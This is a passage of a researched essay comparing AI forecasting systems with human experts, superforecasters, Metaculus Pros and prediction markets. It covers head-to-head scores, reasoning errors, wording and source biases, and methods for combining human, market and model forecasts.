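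The researchers first found that judges were less likely to jail defendants who looked better groomed. They then repeated the procedure to find what grooming did not explain, and found that judges were also less likely to jail defendants with heavier or fuller faces. People who work in the courts had not known about either pattern. The link remained after the researchers accounted for each defendant's predicted risk, so it looks like an error rather than a sensible use of appearance.

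The two hypotheses this procedure produced still need to be tested by experiment. A well-groomed defendant may also speak more calmly at the hearing, and the judge may be responding to that instead. But an analyst who had only compared judges' decisions with a risk score would have found mistakes without suspecting that grooming played a role.

### Political scientists, a crowd and three AI systems

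Forecasts of public events avoid some of these difficulties because everyone answers the same question, and the outcome usually becomes known regardless of what anyone forecast. Bright Line Watch's *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026) compares political scientists' forecasts with those of the Metaculus crowd and three AI forecasters, Mantic, Preseen and FutureSearch, all of which have placed high in Metaculus contests. In July 2026 the project, which surveys political scientists about American democracy, asked 568 of them for the chances of six events, using the exact rules of questions on Metaculus.

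Bright Line Watch corrects for the experts' known pessimism by fitting a curve to their past median forecasts and the outcomes. It also publishes the raw medians, but the table uses the corrected ones.

| Event | Period | Forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| The president suspends habeas corpus, the right to challenge detention in court | 2027–28 | All between 4% and 11% |
| A nominee for statewide office is kept off the ballot | 2025–26 | All between 2% and 5% |
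| The Justice Department announces an investigation or prosecution of a leading opponent | 2027–28 | All between 46% and 61% |
| A journalist faces charges under the Espionage Act | 2027–28 | All between 13% and 30% |
| Two or more losing candidates for governor or the Senate refuse to concede | 2026 elections | Experts 14%, Metaculus 17%, AI systems 26%, 37% and 42% |
| The president or another official directs law enforcement not to enforce a court order | 2027–28 | Metaculus 45%, experts and AI systems between 11% and 24% |

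On the question about court orders, the experts were on the same side as the AI systems and the crowd differed from both, so the disagreements in the table are not simply between people and AI systems.

The forecasts were also made on different dates. Mantic's are from June 16, FutureSearch's from July 7 to 27, the experts' from July 10 to 27 and the crowd's from August 11. The main report dates Preseen's to July 21, but Bright Line Watch elsewhere dates Preseen's yes-or-no forecasts to July 8. These differences matter most for events that could happen on any day before a deadline, because the chance shrinks as time runs out. Mantic gave a 41% chance that the Justice Department would go after a leading opponent by the end of 2026, and the crowd gave 45%. If the risk is the same every day, Mantic's 41% on June 16 becomes about 32% by August 11, which widens the gap from 4 points to 13.

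The clearest human errors came from a wider comparison of the crowd with the AI systems on 26 questions about 2025–2026. One question was whether a senior military leader on active duty would join an election campaign. The crowd gave 7%, FutureSearch 99% and Preseen 100%. Both systems cited Nancy Lacore, until recently the head of the Navy Reserve, who had filed on January 20 to run for Congress. She did so less than six months after leaving active duty, which met the question's rules. Metaculus then resolved the question Yes. The crowd had missed an event from months earlier, as had Mantic, which gave 24% and did not mention Lacore.

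The crowd also gave a 13% chance that a cabinet agency would award a $100 million benefit to a firm after a $1 million donation to a group linked to the president. FutureSearch gave 92%, citing a contract the Department of Homeland Security had already awarded to the prison company GEO Group. Metaculus resolved that question Yes as well. In a third case, the AI systems' examples led Metaculus to annul a question about mergers because its wording misdescribed what the government agencies do.

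On four other questions, Preseen, FutureSearch or both gave a high probability because they read past events as already meeting the rules, but Bright Line Watch found the evidence insufficient. For example, Preseen gave 98% to the repeal of a state law against abusive lawsuits, while the crowd gave 3%. Of the seven large gaps of this kind, two exposed an error by the crowd, one exposed a badly written question, and four arose from a reading that the organizers did not accept. Resolving each one meant looking up a contract, a filing or a rule, and none required a long record of past forecasts.

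Without such cases, the two sides agreed much more. The correlation between the crowd forecast and the median AI forecast was 0.30 for 2025–2026 and 0.88 for 2027–2028, when none of the forecast events could have happened yet. The large gaps that remain for the later period look more like differences of judgment. For instance, the crowd gave a 66% chance that the president's net worth would reach four times its earlier value, and the AI systems gave 14% to 31%.

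Selective labels can appear here too, in a milder form. A question about whether something will happen by December 31 can resolve Yes on any day but usually can't resolve No until the end. By August 2026, 11 of the 37 events that Bright Line Watch was tracking for 2025–2026 had happened. If forecasters had been scored on only those 11, the most pessimistic would have done best, and anyone who gave every event a 100% chance would have had a perfect score. This is a reason to measure the experts' pessimism only on forecast periods that have ended, as Bright Line Watch did.

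An AI forecaster can point to the same bias without proving it. In Bright Line Watch's *Violence, redistricting, and democratic norms in Trump's America* (2025), the experts' forecasts broadly matched the crowd's once corrected for past errors, and the AI forecaster Mantic put most events lower than either. The people may still have been too pessimistic, or Mantic may have been too complacent, and only outcomes can settle which. The correction assumes that the experts' old errors continue, and it doesn't explain their pessimism. Metaculus forecasters compete for accuracy prizes, whereas a scholar answering a survey might raise a number to give a warning. In that case, the disagreement would again reflect different aims.

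Four of the six shared questions concern 2027–2028 and remain open. Of the other two, only the one about refusing to concede had a wide gap. Metaculus resolved the same question No for 2021–2022 and 2023–2024. Reports after the elections of November 3, 2026 were mixed. Political Wire's *Election Deniers Not Contesting Their Massive Losses* (2026) quoted *Wired* as finding that people who had predicted a rigged vote seemed to accept defeat. Eight days later, Political Wire's *The Concession Call Is No Longer a Given* (2026) quoted the *New York Times* as saying that refusals might be more frequent than ever. Senator Dan Sullivan of Alaska had not conceded when the state certified his defeat on November 23 (Gooding, 2026, *Mary Peltola's Alaska senate election result Is certified*), but he did so the next day (Hanson, 2026, *Dan Sullivan Concedes Alaska Senate Race While Citing Election Probes*).

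That removes one possible refusal, and a Yes requires two refusals, but it doesn't show what every other losing candidate did. A No would favour the experts' 14% over the median AI forecast of 37% by only about 1.4 to 1, while a Yes would favour the AI forecast by about 2.6 to 1.

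## Where do AI forecasters now differ from top human forecasters, and what does that reveal?

Metaculus runs a harder test for AI forecasters than Bright Line Watch, which did not choose its political scientists for their forecasting record and has many questions still open. In most seasons since 2024, Metaculus has given the same questions to a team of ten Pro Forecasters and a large field of AI forecasters. These questions usually resolve within a few months.

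### Ten Pros against ten AI forecasters

In September, Wilson (2026) reported on the spring 2026 round in *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*. The round had 173 AI forecasters and 297 scored questions. Each week Metaculus also gave the Pros a random selection of the questions, and both groups forecast 99 of them in total.

Metaculus selects the ten AI forecasters with the highest total scores on questions the Pros did not answer, so luck on the questions both teams answered can't affect who makes the AI team. It chooses Pros for clear explanations as well as a strong record. On a yes-or-no question, each team's forecast is the median of its members' forecasts.

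The Pros have three days per question and can see and discuss one another's forecasts. Metaculus keeps their contest private so that AI forecasters can't copy from it. The AI forecasters answer in the last hour and a half of the same three days, and the Pros can't see their answers either. Metaculus scores each side's forecast as it stands when the question closes. This removes most of the gaps that come from timing or copying, though *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a Metaculus review, points out that Pros use language models too.

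| Season | AI team's head-to-head score | 95% interval | AI team's probability for what happened, compared with the Pros' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 | 11% lower |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 | 9% lower |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 | 16% lower |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 | 18% lower |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 | 1% lower |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −7 to 6 | 0.3% lower |

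The last column converts the scores into a typical (geometric average) ratio of probabilities, so "18% lower" is like 41% against 50%. The summer interval is derived from the p-value of 0.935 that Wilson reports. The Pros won clearly in three of the first four seasons. They have also been ahead in both seasons since, but by margins that could easily be due to luck. The small change between spring and summer is not evidence that the AI team improved further.

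Individual results changed more, with nine of the ten Pros beating every AI forecaster in spring but only four doing so in summer. The choice of AI forecaster also matters. A team of all 274 entrants in the summer contest would have scored −12.08, so an expert who disagrees with an average AI forecaster is still usually disagreeing with a weaker forecaster than a Pro.

Two teams can have the same average score and still disagree a lot on individual questions. The width of each interval reflects how much the head-to-head scores varied from question to question. In Q2 2025 the standard deviation of these scores was about 42 points, roughly the score when one team gives 40% to what happens and the other gives 60%. By spring 2026 it was about 18 points, which corresponds to roughly 50% against 60%. The summer interval is wider than the spring one, so unless Metaculus used far fewer questions,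 the teams disagreed more sharply in summer, even though their average scores were closer.

### A human record from July 2024

The other well-known comparison is on ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs. In July 2026 the institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Half of the benchmark's questions are "dataset" questions that a program generates from series such as stock prices, and half are "market" questions taken from prediction markets and forecasting sites. AI systems had matched the superforecasters on dataset questions in May. In July, a system from Cassi AI became the first to rank above them on market questions, which the institute considers the better test of human-like skill because they are often about one-off events.

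The institute tested whether each leading system was as accurate as the superforecasters overall. The p-value was 0.41 for Cassi's system and between 0.14 and 0.16 for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, so none differed significantly from the superforecasters. This does not prove equal accuracy, which the institute itself describes only as "likely".

The human forecasts have not been updated. Dominus (2026) notes in *The Copier Line* that 39 superforecasters made their forecasts on a single day, July 21, 2024, while the AI systems have answered later questions. To compare them, ForecastBench subtracts the market price's Brier score on each market question from the forecaster's. The superforecasters beat the market by 0.0173 on their 57 resolved market questions, and Cassi's system beat it by 0.0220 on its own set of questions. The 95% interval for the superforecasters alone runs from 0.0016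 to 0.0354, about seven times as wide as the 0.0047 difference between the two results.

This comparison between 2024 and 2026 is valid only if the market was equally hard to beat on both sets of questions. Dominus found that forecasters beat the market by the most when its price is near 50%, so a set with many such questions would make whoever answered it look better. The superforecasters' set gave them almost no such advantage. The adjustment can't show whether markets themselves have become harder to beat since 2024.

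Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* (2026) objects that the benchmark compares improving machines with old forecasts by people who worked largely alone and barely updated them. Superforecasters normally work in teams and revise often, and the company cites randomized trials in which teams did better than individuals. Good Judgment has a financial interest in the answer because it sells forecasts made by superforecasters to governments and companies, and it owns the trademark on the word.

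The objection to ForecastBench is fair, and the institute itself lists the age of the human forecasts as a caveat. It promised a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026 but had apparently not published any results by early December. Metaculus has more recent human evidence, from Pros who forecast live and talk to each other. In July, about five weeks before the spring results came out, Good Judgment could still say that the Pros had led every season "by a large margin".

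### The Metaculus Cup

The Metaculus Cup is an open contest with about fifty questions a season. The review of AI forecasting reports that Metaculus' own simple AI forecasters, which use a single prompt, came 37th out of 551 in summer 2025, 23rd out of 539 that autumn, and 33rd out of 1,130 in spring 2026. Systems built specially for forecasting have done much better. According to Astral Codex Ten, Preseen's came third in the spring cup, behind two people.

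On August 20, while the summer cup was still running, de Neufville found AI forecasters in five of the top ten places, including first, fourth and fifth. When the cup finished in September, AI systems held the top two places, and AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026) reported that no AI had won before.

With only fifty questions, luck can affect the results a lot, and entrants who want to win may do better by taking risks than by stating what they believe. De Neufville, whose employer competes in the cup, compares these results to exhibition matches. Like the Pro comparison, the cup results show that the best AI forecasters are now close to the best people, but they are weak evidence on which side is ahead.

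### More wins for the Pros, bigger wins for the AI team

The Pros won 64% of the 99 questions in spring 2026, but the AI team's wins were larger. The Pros' higher share of wins was probably not luck. If each side had been equally likely to win each question, a split that uneven would happen only about one time in a hundred. The pattern could mean that each side has a blind spot, with the AI team slightly off on ordinary questions and the Pros occasionally missing something big.

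The same pattern can appear without either side missing anything. Suppose the Pros give every unlikely event a 4% chance, the AI team gives each one 8%, and such events happen 5.8% of the time.

- If the event doesn't happen, the AI team scores 100 × ln(0.92 / 0.96) = −4.3.
- If it happens, the AI team scores 100 × ln(0.08 / 0.04) = +69.3.
- The average is 0.942 × (−4.3) + 0.058 × 69.3, which is almost exactly zero.

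The Pros beat the AI team on 94% of these questions, but the two tie overall. The Pros are a little too confident and the AI team is a little too cautious, and both would be better calibrated with forecasts of about 6%. These calibration errors explain the disagreement, so there is no need to look for a fact that one side missed.

If the Metaculus crowd had a true blind spot, the AI team's large wins would come from cases such as the retired admiral's campaign filing, which the crowd had overlooked, and someone could point to a document that existed before the question closed. If the wins instead come whenever something surprising happens, whatever the subject, overconfidence is the better explanation. Telling the two apart requires looking at individual questions, because both can produce the same total score.

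The obvious next step is to split the scores by question type. The rough standard errors here assume that scores varied as much within each type as overall.

| Question type | Q2 2025 | Spring 2026 | Spring questions | Rough standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | −14.8 | −2.51 | 63 | 2.3 |
| Multiple choice | −32.9 | −5.02 | 9 | 6 |
| Numeric | −23.2 | +3.47 | 21 | 4 |

None of the spring scores is much more than one standard error from zero. The AI team's lead on numeric questions looks especially uncertain, because in Q2 2025 it did worse on them than on yes-or-no questions. Multiple choice has been its worst type in three seasons, including Q1 2025, so a weakness there is more believable than it would be from nine questions alone.

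Even a solid difference between question types might have little to do with forecasting skill. People enter numeric forecasts by clicking on a screen, while AI forecasters submit theirs through a program. When the answer had to be a whole number, some makers of AI forecasters used this to put all the probability on whole numbers, which raises the score even if the forecaster has no better idea of the answer. Metaculus changes the format of such questions when it notices.

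Mechanical faults, by contrast, lower AI forecasters' scores. Metaculus' review describes a leading AI forecaster that lost 80 points on one question by mixing up its units, and several makers reported systems that mistook open questions for resolved ones and gave near-certain answers. One 80-point loss lowers a 99-question average by 0.8, which is most of the spring gap, although taking the median of ten forecasts will usually limit the effect of one mistaken forecast. When an AI forecaster gives 2% and the expert gives 60%, it is worth ruling out a fault of this kind before considering more interesting explanations.

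### Reading the research behind a forecast

Explaining a gap between AI and human forecasts requires knowing what the AI forecaster read and how it reasoned. FutureSearch, whose forecasts appear in Bright Line Watch's comparison, built a test that records AI forecasters' every search, every page they read and every step of their reasoning. *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* (Liptay, Schwarz et al., 2026) describes the test, Bench to the Future 2, which has 1,417 questions about events from October to December 2025. FutureSearch saved about 10,100 web pages for each question when it wrote the question. The AI forecasters search only those pages, so they can't come across the outcome, and anyone can rerun the same forecast later.

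Giving forecasters a fixed set of documents makes it possible to separate their research from their judgment. Liptay and colleagues had four language models do their own research, then had the same models forecast from summaries someone else had prepared.

| Model | Brier score, own research | Brier score, same summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.131 | 0.153 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.143 | 0.141 |
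| GPT-5.4 | 0.151 | 0.156 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.165 | 0.163 |

Claude Opus 4.6 was the best forecaster when it did its own research, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was the best when everyone had the same material. Much of Opus's lead therefore came from finding better information. The same comparison would work between an AI forecaster and an expert. If their gap closes once both have read the same file, it was about information, and if it stays the same, they weigh the evidence differently. (Newer models have since replaced all four of these, so the ranking itself is of little use now.)

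The study has no human forecasts; human experts reviewed the mistakes afterwards. FutureSearch had also built a stronger AI system, which averaged several runs, looked at related questions and corrected for known biases. It scored 0.119, against 0.130 for Opus on the same questions. The experts read 130 of Opus's forecasts, made up of the 5% with the worst scores and the 5% that trailed the stronger system by the most. Comparing Opus with the stronger system guarded against hindsight, because if another system made a much better forecast from the same pages without knowing the outcome, a better forecast was possible.

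The experts considered most of the 130 forecasts to be of high quality and found serious reasoning errors in 24 (18%). This is probably the study's most useful figure for anyone investigating a gap between AI and human forecasts, because these were among the worst misses in the whole set, yet skilled readers found no serious flaw in the rest. In those cases, either something unlikely happened or the reviewers shared the AI's blind spot. The review also skipped forecasts that scored well, some of which may have been right for bad reasons.

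In some of its errors, Opus showed that the most extreme version of an event was unlikely and then lowered its probability for a milder version too. In others, it kept using a base rate after something had disrupted the process behind it, or reached a good forecast and then replaced it with a more cautious one. The reviewers thought its most important errors were misjudging whether leaders would do what they had said and failing to see what those leaders wanted.

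One question was whether the union of Nigerian university lecturers would begin a new national strike of at least a week between mid-October and the end of 2025. The union had just started a two-week warning strike, and its president said that the next one "will be total and there will be no going back". Opus gave a 72% chance. The stronger system gave 30%, and its reasoning included three points against a new strike: the two sides had made progress on five of seven demands, the union usually allows a few weeks' grace after a warning strike, and universities close for Christmas anyway. The union suspended its strike in October and signed an agreement in December. Opus's research record includes the president's statement that the union would meet again before deciding anything, but its final reasoning omits that condition.

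The other case was a Brazilian bill on recycling and waste, which the lower house had repeatedly scheduled for a vote but never voted on. Opus gave a 30% chance that the house would pass it by the end of the year, based mostly on that history. The stronger system gave 70% because Brazil was about to host COP30, the United Nations climate summit, and its politicians wanted an achievement to present there. The house passed the bill 12 days before the summit opened.

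In the Brazilian case, Opus ran the question twice. In the first run, it made 17 searches about bill numbers and procedure and none about the climate summit. In the second, it found the summit, gave it little weight, and forecast 35%. An expert who forecast 70% would have seen nearly the same gap both times. Telling Opus about the summit might have closed the gap in the first run, but it would have changed nothing in the second because Opus had already found that information.

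Running a forecast several times helps separate noise from consistent mistakes. FutureSearch ran Opus eight times on each of 200 questions that had proved difficult for another model. On 75, the eight forecasts fell on both sides of 50%, so a single run could have created or hidden a disagreement with an expert by chance. On another 89, all eight fell on the wrong side. Some of those will be blind spots, but others will be reasonable forecasts, such as 20% for an event that happened anyway.

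Liptay and colleagues also compared the written reasoning of the stronger system with that of the ordinary models. The stronger system made how its forecast could turn out wrong one of the three most prominent themes in 38% of its explanations, compared with 4% to 10% for the ordinary models. This is suggestive at best, because FutureSearch had given the stronger system a fixed structure for its explanations, which may have called for such a passage, and a single language model rated the themes.

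### A tilt that depends on the wording

A model may also lean in one direction whatever the evidence. Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, asked 16 language models for the chance that something would succeed and, separately, for the chance that it would fail. The scenarios were 60 short invented ones, such as a person starting a business. The two answers ought to add up to 100. The study's measure of bias is the amount by which they exceed it:

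skew = P(success) + P(failure) − 100

The study classifies fourteen models as optimistic because they had a positive skew, from about 4 to 17 points, and two of Anthropic's larger models as pessimistic because their skew was negative.

The formula doesn't justify those labels. It measures whether a model gives too much probability to whichever outcome the question names. A model that gives success 60% and failure 50% has a skew of +10, but so does one that gives success 50% and failure 60%, which is not an optimistic forecast. A model that gave every venture a 95% chance of success and a 5% chance of failure would have no skew. The scenarios are also invented, so there are no outcomes to show which of the two answers is closer to the truth.

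When an AI forecaster disagrees with an expert, part of the gap may come from how the question is worded. Suppose the AI gives 55% when asked whether the central bank will cut its interest rate, and also 55% when asked whether it will not. These answers imply a 55% and a 45% chance of a cut, which average to 50%. If the expert says 70%, averaging widens the gap from 15 points to 20. Asking both ways is still necessary if the model is warned about its bias, because a warning removed only about a third of GPT-5.4's 10-point skew in Cho and Koshiyama's test. When a scenario stated the base rate, the skew disappeared in all 16 models, so the problem arises when a model has to estimate the probability itself.

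The size and sign of the skew depended mostly on the model. The researchers compared versions of each model before and after the training that turns it into a chat assistant. This training lowered the skew in all five Qwen models and raised it in all four Llama models. An expert's forecast could therefore seem too low compared with one AI forecaster's and too high compared with another's.

### A tilt that comes from the sources

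In *Belief Propagation in LLM World Models*, Khandoga, Kostiuk and colleagues (2026) traced a bias to what the models had read. Several models forecast prices up to a week ahead in 111 prediction markets about the war in Ukraine, 65 of them on whether one side would control a particular town by a certain date. Each model forecast first from price data alone, then with English-language news, maps and traders' comments added, and finally with Ukrainian sources such as army reports and military bloggers added as well.

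The models' forecasts leaned toward Russian capture by an average of 2.0 points with the price data alone and 3.4 points with the English articles. When the articles raised a forecast of capture, they moved it in the wrong direction 64% to 72% of the time. The same thing happened to a model whose training data already included the outcomes, which suggests that the articles caused the errors, rather than gaps in the model's knowledge. The models' reasoning contained 60 discussions of what would follow "if Russia succeeds" and none of what would follow if Ukraine did.

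Adding the Ukrainian sources reduced the lean in all three models tested with them. The forecasts also became more accurate on average, but the improvement was too small to rule out chance. The English material did not harm forecasts about negotiations and sanctions in the same way, so the problem is limited to one subject rather than English news in general.

All these figures compare the models with the market price, because only three of the 65 territorial markets resolved Yes. The price was about 3.5 points too high compared with outcomes, so the models were probably further from the truth than from the market. The lean accounts for only 2% to 9% of the models' total error, but it matters for disagreements because it always points the same way. If an expert who reads Ukrainian military bloggers is consistently a few points lower than the AI, the gap may reflect a real error in the AI's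 forecasts. An expert who relies on the same English newspapers as the AI will tend to agree with it, and both will be too high.

### Geopolitics and the Federal Reserve

Good Judgment argues more broadly that people keep an advantage where data are scarce. In the company's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026), its head, Warren Hatch, calls machines "backward looking by definition" in such settings. The company points to a survey in which many forecasters said that AI does well on weather, sports and finance but struggles with geopolitics. It adds that some of ForecastBench's market questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, can be answered with a climate database.

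The errors that FutureSearch's reviewers found are the best support for this view, since the Nigerian and Brazilian cases both depended on what politicians wanted. But the test set leans toward policy and diplomacy, so errors about politicians would be common in it even if the models were no worse on that subject than on others.

Older evidence points the other way. Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, tested 12 models on 464 Metaculus questions from 2024. All 12 did worse than the experts, and 11 had better Brier scores on politics than on economics, the subject with more data. Lu partly attributes this to Metaculus splitting many economic questions into narrow ranges, such as inflation between 2% and 3%. The economic questions may have been harder for everyone, so the models' scores alone can't show on which subject they trail people the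 most.

Recent results are some evidence against a lasting human advantage on social and political questions. Metaculus' spring questions covered geopolitics, elections and law as well as markets, and the AI team finished nearly level with the Pros overall. De Neufville wrote in 2025 that the best language models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions, but by August 2026 he had changed his mind. He now thinks tacit judgment matters less than he had supposed, because people often use it in place of analysis that would take them too long, and an AI can do that analysis. However, the 99 shared questions came from 17 subject categories, about six each, so a human advantage confined to geopolitics could barely affect the total.

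Good Judgment's most specific example is a Financial Times test that compared an AI system, the market and superforecasters on the Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions from November 2024 onwards. The AI did about as well as the market. Before the September 2025 meeting, the superforecasters gave a cut a 100% chance, while the market was in the low 90s and the AI was below 90% for a time, and the Fed did cut rates. Good Judgment says its forecasters have consistently beaten the market on Fed decisions. It also cites the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank in 2023, when futures prices moved sharply toward an end to the Fed's rate rises, while the superforecasters hardly changed their forecasts and were right.

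The September meeting is very weak evidence on its own. If the market was at 92%, the cut favours the superforecasters' 100% forecast over the market's by 1 / 0.92, or 1.09 to 1, and over an AI's 88% by 1.14 to 1. If the Fed had held rates steady, the 100% forecast would have earned the worst possible score. A long record could show a real advantage, but slowly. If the true chance were 99% each time, and the superforecasters said so while the market said 93%, the evidence would take about 70 meetings, or nearly nine years, to reach 20 to 1. The Silicon Valley Bank example is more informative because the two sides were further apart, though Good Judgment chose it after the outcome was known.

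Good Judgment argues that an AI that relies on market prices can at best follow them. The AI in the test named market prices as a main input, but that reflects how this system was set up and need not be true of others. The AIA Forecaster, for example, added information to market prices.

If an economist puts the chance of a particular Fed decision at 70%, while the AI's forecast and the probability implied by the futures market are both 55%, the AI may only be copying the market price. In that case, the economist's disagreement is with the traders, and studying the AI's reasoning will teach the economist little.

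## Do disagreements improve forecasts when human and machine are combined?

Averaging an AI forecast with the market price can improve on that price only if the AI reaches its own number instead of copying the market. Researchers have been testing such combinations on a large scale since 2019.

### A crowd and some formulas

That year, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, ran the Hybrid Forecasting Competition for systems that combined human and machine forecasts. *Hybrid forecasting of geopolitical events* (Benjamin, Morstatter and colleagues, 2023) describes one team's system, SAGE. From April to November, its 547 paid participants forecast 398 questions on topics such as elections, flu cases and oil prices. IARPA's evaluators gave the same questions to a control group of 538 people, who used a different website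 and saw no machine forecasts.

SAGE's machine forecasts came mostly from simple formulas that extend a series of past figures and don't take news into account. The team had charts of past figures for 177 of the questions and randomly divided its participants into three groups. One group saw only the charts, another also saw a formula's forecast, and a third could also change the formula's settings, though few did. Participants decided how much weight to give the forecast. On average, those who saw it were no more accurate than those who saw only the charts, and only the more skilled participants did better with it.

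The team then pooled the human and formula forecasts. They kept the most recent 40% of people's forecasts and gave more weight to people with better records. They counted a formula's forecast as equal to those of eight average people on questions with a series of past figures, and four on other questions. A formula counted as eight people had half the weight in a pool with eight average people, and a tenth in a pool with 72.

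The best hybrid had a Brier score of 0.307, compared with 0.340 for the best pool of the control group's forecasts. (IARPA added up the errors over all the possible answers, so the worst possible score was 2.) That is an improvement of about 10%, but little of it came from the formulas. The winning entry also used the control group's forecasts, so it drew on twice as many people. When the team reran the contest step by step, better pooling of the control group's forecasts produced 31% of the improvement. Adding SAGE's own participants brought the total to 97%, and adding the formulas to the pool supplied the last 3%. Some of SAGE's participants had seen a formula's forecast, so the formulas may have contributed slightly more than 3%.

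The formulas helped more when there were fewer people. When the team deleted random forecasters from the records, pools that included a formula lost less accuracy than pools without one. The formulas and the pooled human forecasts also tended to go wrong on different questions, and the correlation between their scores was only 0.3. Combining the two helped a little on average, but the team could not find any kind of question on which one was consistently better, and had almost no way to predict which would be more accurate on a given question. Even late in the season, a program could distinguish questions where the formula would beat the crowd from those where it would not only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

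### Learning the weights from resolved questions

SAGE gave a formula's forecast the weight of a fixed number of people. Tiwari and colleagues instead learned the weights from resolved questions, separately for each source of forecasts. They used 4,974 yes-or-no questions that already had a forecast from a market, a crowd or, for subjects such as economic statistics, a set of formulas. They asked four openly available language models, two from OpenAI and two from Meta, to forecast the same events without seeing the news or the existing forecast. In a separate run where the models did see the existing forecast, the value of combining their forecasts with it fell by roughly half.

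The method goes through the questions in date order. For each one, it does the following:

1. It collects the earlier questions whose outcomes were known by then. If there are fewer than 150, it returns the existing forecast unchanged.
2. It finds the weights on the existing forecast and the four models' forecasts that would have given the lowest Brier score on those questions. The weights must add up to 1, but some can be negative.
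3. It finds a second set of weights using only questions from the same source, such as one prediction market.
4. It mixes the two sets, using the n / (n + 50) rule described earlier to set the share of the source's own weights.
5. It combines the forecasts with these weights, trims the result to between 0 and 1, and recalibrates it against the method's own past record.

The mixing in step 4 is called shrinkage. Suppose the estimated total weight for the language models is 0.45 based on a source's 25 resolved questions, but 0.15 based on the questions from all sources together. The source's own estimate gets a share of 25/75, or one third, so the models get a weight of 0.25. After 450 questions, that share would be 90%.

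| Forecast | Brier score | Compared with the calibrated existing forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Existing forecast, recalibrated on past questions | 0.0757 | |
| Best single language model | 0.0946 | 24.94% worse |
| Best mix of the language models alone | 0.0873 | 15.3% worse |
| Existing forecast and models, one set of weights for all sources | 0.0743 | 1.9% better |
| Existing forecast and models, weights for each source | 0.0732 | 3.35% better |

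The language models were less accurate than the best single forecast, but combining them with it improved accuracy by 3.35% (95% interval 1.8% to 4.9%). The data did not show that any of four more elaborate ways of combining the forecasts did better.

The pool improved the Brier score by 0.0025, the same gain an expert gets from moving a 70% forecast to 65% when such events happen 65% of the time. So the pool corrected the existing forecasts by roughly five percentage points on a typical question.

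These language models can't have known any recent facts that the crowd lacked, because their training data ended in 2023 or 2024 and they could not search. They more likely contributed a reasonable base rate, which pulls back a price that a few traders have pushed too far. If so, the gap between a language model and a crowd often reflected noise in the crowd's forecast. That would also explain where the gains were largest.

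### Busy markets leave less to add

| Source of the existing forecast | Questions | Gain in Brier score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polymarket, a real-money prediction market | 1,904 | 0.0004 | −0.0001 to 0.0009 |
| Manifold, a market that runs mostly on play money | 1,037 | 0.0037 | 0.0024 to 0.0051 |
| Crowd questions from ForecastBench | 912 | 0.0031 | 0.0018 to 0.0044 |
| INFER, a crowd-forecasting site | 601 | 0.0048 | 0.0028 to 0.0067 |
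| Formulas applied to FRED, a database of US economic statistics | 214 | 0.0079 | 0.0031 to 0.0127 |

Polymarket supplied 38% of the questions but only about 6% of the total gain. The intervals for four smaller sources, with 306 questions between them, all include zero.

Tiwari and colleagues also ranked the market and crowd questions by participation (the amount of trading or the number of forecasters) and divided them into four equal groups. They measured the gains in each group with a simpler test, fitting one weight for the average of the four models on the group's earlier questions and applying it to the later ones.

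| Participation | Models' total weight | Gain in Brier score in the simpler test |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | 0.20 | 0.0020 |
| Second quarter | 0.15 | 0.0013 |
| Third quarter | 0.08 | 0.0007 |
| Highest quarter | 0.03 | 0.0001 |

Suppose a crowd gives a 70% chance of a rate cut and the language models' forecasts are all 55%. Using the weight for questions with the least participation lowers the combined forecast to 67%, while the weight for questions with the most participation lowers it only to 69.6%. So how far the same 15-point gap should move the forecast depends on how many people produced the 70%. A single expert is a small crowd, which suggests that an AI forecaster should get more weight against one person than against a market, though the study included no individual experts. Participation wasn't randomly assigned, so questions with more of it may have differed in other ways.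 The pattern still held after the researchers accounted for the source, the time left and how close the existing forecast was to 0% or 100%.

The language models' forecasts were retrospective, so the risk of leaked outcomes described earlier applies to all these results. The researchers also held back 1,173 questions from late February 2026 onward as a final check. The gain on these was 0.0023, close to the original 0.0025, but the interval ran from −0.0004 to 0.0049. Because that interval includes zero, the check is consistent with the main result but doesn't confirm it. The models were also small or old by current standards and could not look anything up, so the study can't show how much a current AI forecaster with a search engine would add.

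### Stronger systems against market prices

*AIA Forecaster* describes a much stronger system, developed by the investment firm Bridgewater, that searches the news and combines ten separate forecasts. The firm tested it on 1,610 prediction-market questions about politics, economics and technology from April and May 2025. The system's Brier score was 0.126 and the market's was 0.111. The fitted mix described earlier, with a third of the weight on the AI, scored 0.106. The developers estimated that score by leaving out each question in turn while fitting the weight.

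The 1,610 questions provide less evidence than their number suggests, because they came from only 322 markets, with five forecast dates for each. The 95% interval for the AI's weight runs from 0.12 to 0.47. The developers mixed the AI's forecast with the raw market price, so some of the gain might have come from recalibrating the market. They also included any market with at least 5,000 contracts traded, which can mean a total payout of $5,000 if each contract pays a dollar. Some of these markets may therefore have been as lightly traded as those on which Tiwari and colleagues found the largest gains.

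Studies from 2026 disagree about whether newer models also improve forecasts when combined with market prices. *Forecasting Future Language* (2026) found that they did for one kind of contract, which pays out if a company's executives use a particular word on a call with investors. The study used historical records, and its result may not apply to other contracts.

The other result, from *ForecastGym*, is less encouraging. Tao, Li and Fan (2026) collected 150 questions from Polymarket and Kalshi in September 2026 and saved what four search services returned every two days until each event. After the outcomes were known, they gave the saved search results to four language models released between June and September 2026, so the models could not see anything published later.

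| Forecast (144 resolved questions) | Last forecast before the event | All forecast dates |
|---|---|---|
| Market price | 0.176 | 0.199 |
| Average of the four models | 0.219 | 0.224 |
| Half models, half market | 0.189 | 0.205 |
| One fifth models, four fifths market | 0.179 | 0.200 |

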